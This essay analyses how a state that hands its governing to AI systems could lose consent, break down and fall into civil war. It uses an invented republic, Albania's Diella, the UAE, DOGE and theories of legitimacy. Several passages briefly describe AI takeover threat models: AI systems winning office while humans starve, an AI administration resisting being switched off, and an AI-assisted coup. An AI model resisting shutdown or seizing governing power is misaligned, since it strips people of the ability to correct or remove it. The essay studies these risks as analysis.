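# Civil war and violent breakdown after the collapse of an AI-governed state

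## The scenario and the claims it depends on

The violent breakdown of an AI-governed state is a hypothetical catastrophe in which a country hands most of its governing to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, that government loses the population's consent or stops working, and the country falls into mass unrest or civil war. An AI-governed state is one in which AI systems make most binding public decisions and people cannot in practice reverse those decisions quickly. No such state exists today. The scenario draws on two fields that are rarely combined: political science, which studies why people stop obeying governments and why civil wars start, and catastrophic risk research, which studies how AI could contribute to deaths on a very large scale.

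Suppose that over fifteen years an imaginary republic of nine million people moves its tax assessment, pensions, public payroll, fuel rationing and police deployment onto AI systems, which two suppliers run from three data centres. The systems work well, so the ministries stop replacing officials who retire. Then a revised formula cuts the northern provinces' fuel allocation by a third. Northerners appeal, but the appeals go to the same systems that produced the formula. Dockers strike, many households stop paying tax, and someone burns down a substation that feeds one of the data centres. When the operators shift its load to the other two, a fault corrupts the payroll records, and soldiers, police and nurses go seven weeks without pay. Parliament votes to bring back government by officials, but almost none of the remaining staff know how to rebuild the payroll or have the legal power to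 issue payments. A northern governor raises a militia to guard the fuel depots, and army officers in the capital seize the remaining data centres. Each side offers to share control of the restored systems, but neither believes the other, because whoever restarts them will control the state's money and the police, and by autumn the two sides are shelling each other.

The story rests on five claims:

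1. A state delegates most of its governing to AI systems. (Delegation comes in degrees, from advice to command.)
2. That government loses consent or stops working.
3. People cannot take over in time.
4. Armed groups form and fail to agree.
5. The violence grows to a catastrophic scale.

Any of these claims can fail even if the ones before it hold. With a tested backup of the payroll and a few hundred clerks authorised to use it, the republic might have suffered no more than a bad month of strikes. A neighbour that both sides trusted might have guaranteed a deal over the data centres. The shelling does not establish the claim about scale, because a global catastrophe, as that claim defines it, kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years. That is more than 800 million people, about ninety times the republic's population, so its war would have to spread or set off something larger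 abroad.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask for the same discipline in arguments about human extinction. They argue that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway, and that each step needs a separate explanation: the initial failure, its spread, the failure of a protective barrier, and the loss of any realistic way to recover. The whole pathway can be no more likely than its least likely step.

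### Two routes to breakdown

Lost consent and technical failure are different events. Consent is agreement to be governed, which people can give, refuse or withdraw. An AI government could lose it while its systems work as designed, for example if they allocate fuel as intended but people refuse to go along. Technical failure could strike even a government that most people were content with, through a faulty update, a cyberattack or a supplier's bankruptcy. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen if engineers restored the systems overnight. This would probably ease a crisis caused by an outage alone, but it might worsen one caused by a revolt against AI rule.

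Technical failure and loss of public support could each cause the other. People who put up with AI rule because it paid their pensions on time lose that reason when the pensions stop. Automated administration also needs accurate returns and registrations from the public, and workers to maintain its power supply and cooling, so a population that refuses to cooperate can degrade it without tampering with the software. In the invented republic, the tax strike and the fire came before the payroll fault. No AI-governed state has existed, so nobody has observed this loop in one.

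Both routes also face the difficulty of taking back tasks delegated to AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) treats the use of AI in public administration as a principal–agent problem, in which someone who delegates a task has difficulty controlling whoever carries it out. The paper argues that as governments cut their human administrative capacity, delegation becomes harder to reverse, even after poor performance or public opposition. Those two conditions closely match the two routes, and the difficulty of reversal is relevant to the claim that people cannot take over in time. The paper also describes "failure by success", in which a system that works well early on is used more widely, and the government loses control as a result. The argument describes a tendency and does not establish how long a particular government would need to rebuild a payroll office, which the scenario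 depends on.

The consent route faces a serious objection. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could make states less dependent on their citizens for tax revenue, for the security apparatus and for running the legal system. It compares the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so need less from their taxpayers. A tax strike does little harm to a state funded by the profits of AI systems. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, reads the same paper as assuming that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would prevent revolution. If that is right, lost consent may lead to stable but unpopular rule rather than breakdown. The consent route therefore needs a state that has handed its decisions to machines but still depends on its people for money, labour or force. Such a state is easy to imagine, particularly early on, but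 it is a narrower case than AI rule that people dislike.

An AI government's independence from its citizens does not protect it against technical failure, and may make such a failure worse, because there is less human government to fall back on. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, describe an extreme case in which an AI that rules the whole world halts. Everything it controls stops, including critical infrastructure, while military drones may carry on without supervision and start wars. A single state would be in a better position because its neighbours could send engineers, money or troops, though some people may not welcome the troops.

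### Unrest, collapse, civil war and catastrophe

Arguments about the scenario easily go wrong when "collapse" can mean anything from a lost election to the end of civilisation, so the terms below distinguish the outcomes.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unrest | Large protests, strikes or riots without sustained combat between organised armed groups | The Swing Riots of the early 1830s, when English farm labourers broke threshing machines |
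| Change of government | New people take office under the same constitution | Britain in 1979, when James Callaghan's government lost a confidence vote and then an election |
| Regime change | The rules for gaining and using power change | Portugal in 1974, when army officers overthrew the dictatorship and opened the way to elections |
| State collapse | The state loses the ability to keep order, collect revenue and provide basic services | Chad in 1979, when fighting in the capital broke up the army and the administration |
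| Civil war | Sustained combat within a state between organised armed groups, usually including the government, above a stated number of deaths | El Salvador from 1980 to 1992 |
| Global catastrophe | An event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years | Probably the Black Death, on common estimates of its toll |

Regime change can happen without state collapse, as in Portugal in 1974, when the dictatorship fell but the ministries and courts kept working. An AI-governed state could change regimes just as peacefully, by voting to restore human officials. Whether it also collapsed would depend on its fallback capacity, meaning the people, records, skills and legal powers that would let humans govern if the AI systems stopped. Civil war can also happen without collapse. El Salvador's government kept its capital and ministries through twelve years of fighting, although in Chad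 civil war and state collapse occurred together.

The most widely used measure of civil war comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University in Sweden. UCDP records a state-based armed conflict when two parties, at least one of them a government, use armed force over control of the government or of territory and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. It classifies the conflict as a war if there are at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. UCDP reported that thirteen conflicts, civil and interstate together, reached that threshold in 2025, the most since 1992. The threshold is a convention and varies between datasets. Our World in Data notes that some datasets reserve the word "war" for conflicts with at least 500 deaths and others for those with at least 1,000, and that some count deaths per year while others count them over the whole conflict.

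These coding rules would produce odd results after an AI government failed. UCDP treats whoever controls the capital as the government, regardless of legal right, even if that party controls very little else. In the invented republic, the officers in the capital would count as the government, whatever parliament said. If nobody held the capital, fighting between the same militias would count as "non-state conflict", and a researcher who looked only at wars involving governments would miss it. The definition in the table is a little wider for that reason.

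The count of battle deaths also includes civilians killed in crossfire or bombardment but leaves out people who die because insulin or clean water ran out. In a country that ran its services through a few AI systems, the second group could be larger. UCDP also groups disputes over the type of political system with disputes over who holds office, as conflict over government. A war about whether AI should govern would therefore look the same in the data as a war about who controls the AI, though the two would need quite different settlements.

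Some writers use a higher threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. Turchin and Denkenberger count only human extinction or the end of civilisation. Even for the lower threshold, China and India are the only countries where a war could kill enough people without killing anyone elsewhere.

### How it differs from takeovers, coups and job losses

The scenario begins when officials willingly hand over their work to AI systems, whereas most writing on AI catastrophe concerns an AI that seizes power. The systems need no goals of their own for the rest of the scenario to follow. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) draws this contrast in its account of AI in government. It describes the danger that machines become "the perfect bureaucrats" and judgement migrates to them while the rituals of human rule continue. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman,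 2025) sorts events in which AI contributes to the death of all or almost all humans by who intends to kill: nobody, states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself. In the invented republic, the intention to kill lies with a governor and some army officers.

Critch and Tsimerman also tell a story that begins much as the scenario does. AI systems advise politicians who all but promise to approve whatever the systems recommend, and later the systems win office themselves. The two scenarios share the claim about delegation, but in Critch and Tsimerman's story the machine-run order never breaks down. It keeps working for machines while solar panels cover the farmland and humans starve, and violent protests fail quickly. The distinction would be less clear if an AI administration resisted attempts to switch it off, since people would then face a takeover and a breakdown at once.

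In an AI-assisted coup, a small group of people uses AI to seize power. Plotters have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the country running, but AI could let them do without many of those people. A successful coup gives a few people too much control, whereas in the breakdown scenario nobody has enough. A coup can still happen during the breakdown, as when the officers take the data centres, but by then the government has already failed.

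Unrest over lost jobs has a longer literature, and it is the easiest of these scenarios to confuse with the breakdown of an AI-governed state. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) argues that as human-level AI spreads, falling living standards and a surplus of frustrated elites could lead to civil war. It cites a warning from Peter Turchin and Jack Goldstone, who study the causes of revolutions, that about 75% of past societies in this situation suffered some sort of political collapse. That figure combines revolutions with civil wars and covers societies under human rulers, so it doesn't show how a country behaves when the AI that administers it fails.

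Hindustan Times' *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* warns of "widespread unrest, even revolution" and argues, more convincingly, that job losses need not be large to have political effects. Perhaps two million Americans lost work to Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011, no more than are laid off in an ordinary month, yet the shock helped to bring Donald Trump to office. But this happened through an election, and it resulted in tariffs. Governments can also respond to lost income with money or protected work, whereas a failed AI administration may be unable to pay anyone.

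The grievances can overlap. Wilkins, in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis*, reports on work by the political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who traces anger at AI partly to decisions that people never agreed to, such as companies building data centres in small towns. People already resent this lack of consent in states that humans still run.

Human-run states also face a danger from AI in private hands. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) predicts that the spread of powerful AI through society will be at least as destabilising as the printing press, which it links to civil wars and uprisings against the established order. This argument applies even if the state has not delegated any governing to AI.

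### Research on parts of the chain

No study appears to have examined the whole sequence from delegating government to AI through to catastrophe. Political theorists write about legitimacy and consent, public administration scholars about automation and its failures, conflict researchers about state collapse and civil war, and catastrophic-risk researchers about how disasters spread.

Jedlička comes closest to connecting these. He criticises recent accounts of gradual AI risk for depicting societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and he expects organised conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI economy, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy to it. The criticism is fair, and it matters for any argument that lost consent would have consequences. His historical cases are less convincing. The Luddites, who attacked textile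 machinery in 1811–1812, and the Swing rioters show that people organise against machines, but both movements were mass unrest on the definitions above, and the British state survived them. He also places the conflict early, while AI is still spreading and people are reacting to what they expect from it, rather than after a government has come to depend on AI and then failed.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people to rate separately the likelihood of an AI government that most of humanity finds unacceptable and the likelihood that AI causes civilisation to collapse into anarchy. This report considers how the first could lead to the second, but the separate ratings cannot show how likely respondents thought that was.

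*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines how civil wars and other smaller conflicts could raise the risk of great-power war, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over AI. It notes that research on AI and war has dealt almost exclusively with great powers. The paper therefore bears mainly on the claim about scale. One of its suggestions, which it calls plausible but context-dependent, reverses the order of events in the scenario. A long war wears down a fragile state's institutions, and its leaders turn to AI to replace the administrators and commanders they have lost. If AI-run administrations appear first in countries already at war, a later return to fighting there would be weak evidence that AI rule had caused it.

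## What counts as an AI-governed state, and how close any state is

Many governments already use software to choose which tax returns to audit or which benefit claims to look at first, but nobody would say that software governs them. An AI-governed state would have gone much further. The table lists the steps in between, from AI that only advises to AI that commands police or soldiers. The times in the table are rough because they depend on each country's laws and how many trained staff it still has.

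| What the AI does | Who can overrule it | How fast | What stops if someone switches it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | The official who asked for the advice | At once, by ignoring it | Very little, though work takes longer |
| Decides individual cases, such as pension claims | A caseworker, then a tribunal or court | Days to years, one case at a time | New payments and permits, until staff take over |
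| Drafts rules | The ministers or legislators who must adopt them | At once before adoption; months afterwards, because repeal takes another rule | Work on new rules; old ones stay in force |
| Sets budgets and policy | Cabinet or parliament, if they can write an alternative | Months, often not until the next budget | New allocations to ministries, unless the law extends last year's budget |
| Commands force | A human commander, if the units obey the human | Seconds or minutes, which may be too late | New orders; units may halt or carry on with their last ones |

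A state can be at different steps in different areas. Since the 1980s some warships have carried guns that can automatically pick out and shoot down incoming missiles, but people still write the budgets of the countries that own them. The definition therefore depends on how much of a government has moved up the scale and how far each part has moved. Low steps can also do a lot of damage, because a wrong formula can cut 200,000 pensions overnight and tribunals restore them one at a time.

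In deciding whether AI makes "most binding public decisions", it makes more sense to weigh decisions by what people stand to lose than to count them. A simple count won't work because a country that assesses income tax automatically and fines speeding drivers from camera images may already make most of its decisions by machine, just because there are so many of these. A decision is reversed "quickly" enough if the reversal comes before most of the damage, so the time allowed depends on the harm. A family can cope with a missed pension payment that an official corrects in two days, but after seven weeks they may have lost their home.

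### When a signature is not control

When a human makes the final decision on an AI's suggestion, it is clear who is to blame if the decision is bad, but that person may have had no way of spotting the problem. Officials often point to the human's role when they answer worries about AI. Enio Kaso, who helped to build Albania's AI "minister" Diella, says in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025) that responsibility will always remain with "the human, who accepts whatever Diella is suggesting".

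Suppose an official has to approve 400 of an AI system's benefit decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. She can check that the form has a name and an amount, but not whether the system has matched the claimant to the right employer or applied the right rule. She would sign a wrong decision as readily as a right one, so her control is only nominal. Even with more time, it would still be nominal if overruling the system always meant an hour of paperwork and a complaint from her manager about the backlog.

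A low refusal rate doesn't prove that human control is nominal, since people have few reasons to refuse a good system's decisions. A better test is to mix faulty decisions in with the real ones and count how many the signers catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by sometimes adding the image of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary suitcase.

Whether a state is AI-governed depends on whether anyone in a ministry can assess a decision and get the minister to listen. Ministers have always signed papers they couldn't assess themselves. A health minister who approves a vaccine contract relies on chemists and lawyers, but she can call in the official who wrote the advice and another who disagrees with it. If both opinions come from the same AI model, the second is not an independent check on the first.

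Decisions are harder to review when the system making them updates continually. The Turkish broadcaster TRT World points out that an auditor or judge has to ask which version made a decision, last month's or this morning's. If the government hasn't kept the old version, nobody can rerun the case to see what went wrong.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania's Diella is the most famous case of an AI in government. It grew out of a help-desk assistant that the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) launched in late 2023 on e-Albania, the country's portal for public services, and it took its present name and form in January 2025. Since April 2025, Kaso says, people have been able to get digitally sealed documents from it, such as marriage certificates, within seconds.

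In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, promoted the assistant to his cabinet and said it would fight corruption in public procurement. The legal basis consisted of a few words in two presidential decrees, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). Decree 331 of 12 September appointed Rama as prime minister, and decree 333 of 15 September appointed his ministers. Both also made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister of artificial intelligence". Parliament approved the government on 18 September.

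The government played a recorded speech by Diella's avatar, in traditional Albanian dress, on two large screens in the chamber. Opposition members shouted at Rama as he stood at the lectern. Sali Berisha, who leads the opposition Democratic Party, accused the president of seriously violating the constitution and called for an urgent case in the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*. The party's 39 petitioners argued that the president had invented a ministerial post, given the prime minister duties found in neither the constitution nor any law, and bypassed the rules for appointing ministers. The section on legitimacy and consent discusses whether rule by a machine could be legitimate at all.

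Diella's planned powers were modest compared with its title. Kaso described four procurement tasks, including drafting contract terms, setting out which bidders are eligible and estimating the maximum price. A human would accept or reject each suggestion. This would be advice if officials checked the suggestions, but if they approved them all without checking, the AI would in effect be deciding who could compete for public money.

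A year later it was doing neither, as far as anyone outside the government could tell. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) cites a finding by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) that Diella's role in public tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, who heads the Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that the project was "still in development" and staff had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Diella has no staff, budget or building of its own. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, called it a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

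Rama now talks about Diella mostly as a service. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, he presented it as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026). The government's figures are also about services. In a video message about a new model of centralised procurement, the avatar claimed more than three million interactions and help with more than 160,000 sealed documents since January 2025 (24 Orë, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). It said the overhaul of procurement was still to come.

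This puts Diella's clerical job higher on the scale than its ministerial one. A sealed certificate has legal force, and no clerk has to issue it. But the system only looks up a record and makes no real judgement about the applicant. If someone switched Diella off, Albanians would go back to finding and filling in the right form on the portal themselves.

The Constitutional Court rejected the opposition's petition on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. The majority held that the decrees gave an individual duty to Rama and created no general rule that the court could review. It also held that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute about which institution held which powers. The petition's central complaint was that an AI can't meet the requirements for a minister. The judges answered that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet, and described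 it as a platform without legal personality, unable to act independently. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) reported that Diella's appointment therefore remains in force.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports their view that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, and that presenting Diella as a minister is more than a matter of image. The majority's account fits what Diella does today. The dissent is more useful as a warning, because a government that can call software a minister without legal consequences may later find it easier to treat it as one.

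The court also set limits on any public use of AI. A technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace powers that the constitution and the law give to officials. Institutions must provide human oversight and be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. Responsibility always stays with the official who holds the power. These rules are sensible, but the last one doesn't prevent an official from signing 400 decisions a day without understanding them.

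AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella, faces a criminal case. Prosecutors have examined 19 of its procurement procedures, with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). They allege that a criminal group chose the winners in advance and inflated the prices. No court has tested these allegations yet, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella's platform for the alleged offences. Still, the case shows why an AI may not make procurement incorruptible. The people who run it can change its data and instructions, so corruption could move to them from the officials who award contracts.

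Albania also saw street protests against Rama's government in 2026, but the evidence that they were a revolt against its AI minister, Diella, is very weak. The large opposition rallies early in the year were about corruption charges against Rama's deputy, Belinda Balluku. Telegrafi's *Bilanci njëvjeçar i Diellës*, a satirical column written in Diella's voice, mentions that protesters projected onto the prime minister's office a fake video of the avatar announcing its resignation. Even if this is accurate, the video was a joke at Rama's expense. Because Albania was not under AI rule, the protests can't serve as evidence that people rise up against it.

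### Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United States

The Japanese case involves a party rather than a state, so even an AI with complete control of it would govern nobody outside the party. Path to Rebirth, a small party founded in January 2025, won no seats in that year's elections, and its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, stepped down. His successor, a doctoral student named Koki Okumura, announced that an AI would lead the party and that he would assist it. The AI was to decide matters such as how to distribute resources among members, but would not dictate their political activities. TRT World notes that the party has no seats in the national legislature and must still name a human representative for official filings.

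The United Arab Emirates has more ambitious plans, and its government has the power to carry them out. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to track how laws affect the economy and society and to suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Two months later Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. Officially, the Emirates use AI to advise and to draft rules, and humans approve the results. But the country's Federal National Council can only advise on laws, so very few people can reject an AI's draft, and the public might never find out if those people stopped reading the drafts closely.

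In the United States the push came with deep staff cuts. President Trump's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led unofficially in early 2025, set out to shrink the federal workforce and automate some of its work. *AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, found that DOGE had saved little money and produced few successful examples of automation. That November, Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office, said DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body.

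The most relevant part of DOGE's programme was its "AI Deregulation Decision Tool", which it intended to use to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. A lawyer who spent one hour on each of those 100,000 rules would need more than fifty years. A hundred lawyers could finish in about seven months, so meaningful review is possible, but only if the government keeps enough lawyers. American law provides another check, because an agency usually has to publish a proposal to repeal a rule and consider public comments, and opponents can then sue.

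Schneier and Sanders argue that a tool built to cut regulation carries out its owners' political programme. On this view, the danger at DOGE was that a few people could do far more than before, with fewer officials in their way. That is a serious problem, but it is different from AI rule because the people in charge could still change the tool's instructions or stop using it.

No state is close to meeting the definition. Governments use AI widely for advice, some let automated systems decide routine cases, and a few are trying out AI to draft rules. None of the governments described here has given an AI authority over its budget or general policy.

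### Two hard cases

If a parliament has adopted every law and budget an AI has proposed for ten years, its members could have become only signatories, even though people still formally make every decision. The British monarch has this kind of role. No monarch has refused to sign a bill since 1708, and nobody thinks the monarch makes the law by signing it.

The better test of whether a state is AI-governed is whether members of parliament could reject next year's budget and pass their own before the money ran out. Their record of agreeing with the AI can't settle the question, because its proposals might simply have been good. If members still have drafters, economists and reliable figures that don't come from the AI, they could pass their own budget, and the state is not AI-governed under the definition. If they have none of these, it is AI-governed, provided that the AI's laws and budgets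 determine most of what the government does. A state where members could write their own budget but never dare to, perhaps because voters trust the AI more, is still not AI-governed. That may not last, since a parliament that never uses its economists will be tempted to stop paying for them.

An AI could run every public service without being able to order an arrest. It would assess taxes, pay pensions and decide who gets housing, while human officers commanded the police and the army. On one common view, whoever commands force rules the state, so humans would still be in charge, because they could send officers to the data centres to switch off the machines the same day.

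Switching the machines off would stop the AI, but nobody else would be able to do its work. The police could guard the pension office but couldn't pay the pensions, and their own wages might depend on the same system. An AI that can stop people's benefits or cancel their business licences can also enforce its decisions without the power of arrest. This state counts as AI-governed as long as people can't quickly take the services back. The difference between it and a state with automated police matters a great deal for civil war, because human officers can refuse orders or change sides.

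### Whether states will move up the scale

Cost is the most obvious reason to expect more delegation. A system can handle a claim for a few pence, while a clerk needs a salary and a pension, and each clerk who leaves makes the system harder to do without. As the previous section explained, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* predicts that success will have the same effect. Governments also compare themselves with one another. Albania advertises Diella as a world first, and Kaso says his government uses AI to prepare faster to join the European Union. If the Emirates do make laws in a third of the usual time, investors will ask other governments why they take longer.

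According to TRT World, states first used computers to keep records, then to recommend which cases officials should look at, and in some areas they now let systems enforce penalties automatically. This happened through separate, reasonable purchases by individual offices, with little public argument and no need for a parliament to vote for AI government.

Law, liability and politics push the other way. Most constitutions give powers to named offices that people hold, and the Albanian court would not let a technological tool take over those powers. Even where no law forbids it, liability makes officials cautious, since few people want to answer in court for a decision they couldn't check. Governments also have a political reason to let people check what the machines do. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reported that when Rama announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, he said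 that, contrary to early claims about Diella, the process would not be closed off on its screen and anyone with concerns would be able to check it by hand. He expected the losing bidders to want to inspect every page. Every country has losing bidders with the money and lawyers to press for such checks.

These restraints are much better at stopping open transfers of power than at stopping arrangements in which humans keep only nominal control. A court can strike down a decree that makes an AI the finance minister, but it will find it much harder to object to a human minister who accepts every figure an AI suggests, because the minister has formally approved each one. The restraints also vary between countries. In a state without competitive elections or independent courts, a few people in government could delegate the budget to AI, and might keep the extent of the delegation secret.

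The evidence so far supports sceptics who expect the change to be slow. Albania took a year to get from a ministerial title to a technical specification, and DOGE broke up before it had automated much. But both projects started when AI systems were much less capable than they are in late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what a determined government could do by 2035. An openly declared AI government still looks unlikely in a democracy with working courts. The more likely path is the imaginary republic's, in which each ministry keeps its minister and its name while the number of people who could do the work without the AI falls towards zero.

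## Legitimacy and consent under AI rule

Normative legitimacy is a government's actual right to rule. Sociological legitimacy is the belief among the governed that the government holds and uses its power rightfully. A government can have either without the other. Germany's Weimar Republic had an elected parliament and a democratic constitution, yet many of its judges and army officers never accepted its authority. Many Russian peasants in 1900 believed that God had chosen the tsar, though few philosophers today would say he had a right to rule them.

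Whether people believe a government has the right to rule (sociological legitimacy) matters more for revolt than whether it actually has that right (normative legitimacy), because people act on what they believe. Even a sound proof that an AI government had no right to rule wouldn't cause a dock strike unless the dockers came to believe something like it. The normative question still matters, because an opposition would use philosophers' arguments in its leaflets. It also matters to anyone deciding whether to build such a government or help put down a revolt against it.

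The early twentieth-century German sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a belief and described three grounds for it. People may accept rule out of tradition, because of a leader's extraordinary personal qualities, or because officials hold their posts and give orders under known rules. An AI government would have no tradition behind it for at least a generation. But it might look like an ideal case of rule by law, since software can apply the same rule to nine million people without bribery or anger affecting the result.

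David Beetham, a British political theorist, thought that people's belief in a government's legitimacy was not enough to make it legitimate. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), he asked whether power follows the established rules, whether people can justify those rules by values they share with their rulers, and whether people show consent through actions such as voting or swearing an oath. An AI government could easily follow rules, but if it held no elections, its citizens would have few ways to show consent.

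Obedience is poor evidence of agreement. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, give the example of Meta, which rebuilt its data systems to comply with European privacy law. They attribute this to money rather than admiration for the law, because Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and regulators there have fined it more than €2.5 billion. People might pay tax to an AI government for similar reasons, and a government that treated their payments as approval would overestimate its support.

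### Results and procedure

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished output legitimacy, which a government earns by solving people's problems, from input legitimacy, which it earns by following the wishes people express through elections and other participation. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites Scharpf's view that the European Union's legitimacy depends almost entirely on its results, which makes it fragile when people dispute them. An AI government without elections would depend on results even more, since the EU at least has an elected parliament.

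Procedure also affects whether people accept losing. In 1984 the American psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more willing to accept decisions that went against them. In his account, treatment is fair when people get a chance to speak and officials are neutral, show respect and explain themselves.

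AI may be able to help people accept decisions they disagree with. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experiences of a policy issue. Others can then explore those experiences on a display that also shows predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display made decisions seem more legitimate, even though every participant saw some decisions that went against their own preferences. This is encouraging, but an unwelcome decision in a study is much easier to accept than the loss of a third of your heating fuel. The AI's role was also to help people understand one another, not to rule them.

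Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites a 2021 study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that people in China regarded policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate when they had a proper legal form, even without any guarantee of rights or independent courts. Fair treatment had a larger effect. An AI government could probably gain some acceptance just by publishing its rules and keeping to them.

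How a government is chosen matters most when it performs badly. Voters who blame a recession on the party in office can replace it without changing the constitution. Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, argued in *The Third Wave* (1991) that dictatorships lack this separation between the ruler and the system, so failure discredits both. An AI government would have the same weakness if nobody else could take office in its place.

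### Why good results might not be enough

The philosopher John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for government through algorithms. In "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016) he argued that it endangers legitimacy because it leaves people less able to take part in public decisions or to understand them. He also saw that resisting it could be costly, because the algorithms might make better decisions than people do. Put together with later work by Seth Lazar and Gilad Abiri, his worry leads to a general argument against AI rule:

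1. Legitimate rule needs reasons that the governed can assess, a way for them to contest decisions and remove the ruler, and an author they recognise.
2. AI rule makes the reasons harder to assess.
3. AI rule makes decisions harder to contest and the ruler harder to remove.
4. AI rule makes it harder to see who authorised a decision.
5. AI rule therefore lacks legitimacy, however well it performs.

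The premises do not quite support the conclusion. AI rule could weaken all of these conditions and still leave enough of each. The argument rules out only AI governments that fall below some minimum, and nobody has defined exactly where that minimum is.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defends requirements like these. He defines power as the ability of some people to shape the lives of others who can't do the same to them. Such power exposes people to wrongful interference, makes them unequal and stops them from governing themselves together. Even when power serves a good purpose, the ruler may use it in the wrong way or have no right to use it.

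People who care mainly about results will find this hard to accept. If an AI government halved infant deaths, the parents of the surviving children might not care much who had authorised it. Lazar replies that even under a wise and benign dictator, "you still have good reason to overthrow him just because he's a dictator". Lazar's argument is more convincing as a claim about rights than as a prediction, since few people living comfortably under such a dictator would risk a civil war to remove him.

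Lazar's better reply is that public decisions often lack the safeguards that make it reasonable to take a drug nobody can explain. Trials have shown that the drug works, and patients trust doctors who want them to recover. Officials can count infant deaths, but no trial can discover the right share of fuel for the northern provinces, because the dispute is partly about what northerners deserve. Good results may justify letting an AI run a vaccination programme, but they can't settle who should get what in a national budget.

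Abiri argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full legitimacy crisis, because people care about a ruler's right to rule as well as how well it rules. His main evidence is social media, where he says the platforms made it far easier to speak and organise, but the public came to question why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech.

The platforms have two weaknesses as evidence for Abiri's claim. Many critics think they did serious harm, so they are not a clear example of good performance without legitimacy. Also, billions of people kept using them even as governments regulated them and users complained, so their legitimacy crisis fell far short of a revolt. A state, however, can take people's money and imprison them, and they can't leave it as easily as they can close an account.

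### Reasons people can assess

Lazar argues that a reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out whether the government is using its power properly and has the right to it. This requires the government to be able to show which rule it applied, what evidence it relied on, whether it treated similar cases alike and who was responsible. An explanation of this kind exposed the improper averaging rule in Robodebt, Australia's automated debt scheme. Citizens don't need to understand how a model works internally, and the government doesn't need to explain every decision in advance.

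One objection is that people already obey courts and experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Hardly anyone reads a constitutional judgment, and even fewer could check a central bank's economic model. Human officials may not know their own motives either. Lazar answers that an institution can still show what procedure it followed and what evidence it used, without anyone having to know what a judge was thinking.

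Rost instead answers that people can follow a court's reasoning in a way they could not follow a very advanced AI's. A determined reader can work through a 200-page judgment because the judge thinks much as the reader does. Legislators with economists on their staff can tell whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target. Rost calls this rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled "cognitive comparability", and he argues that theories of government have always taken it for granted.

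To see what happens without it, Rost imagines a superintelligent AI, one far better at governing than any human institution. It has a limited mandate, humans have the legal power to override it, and they must regularly decide whether to renew its authority. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He tests this arrangement on six points:

- whether its authority is legitimate
- whether it is accountable
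- whether humans can correct it or shut it down
- whether people are free from arbitrary power
- whether its mandate stays limited
- whether the wider system could survive its failure

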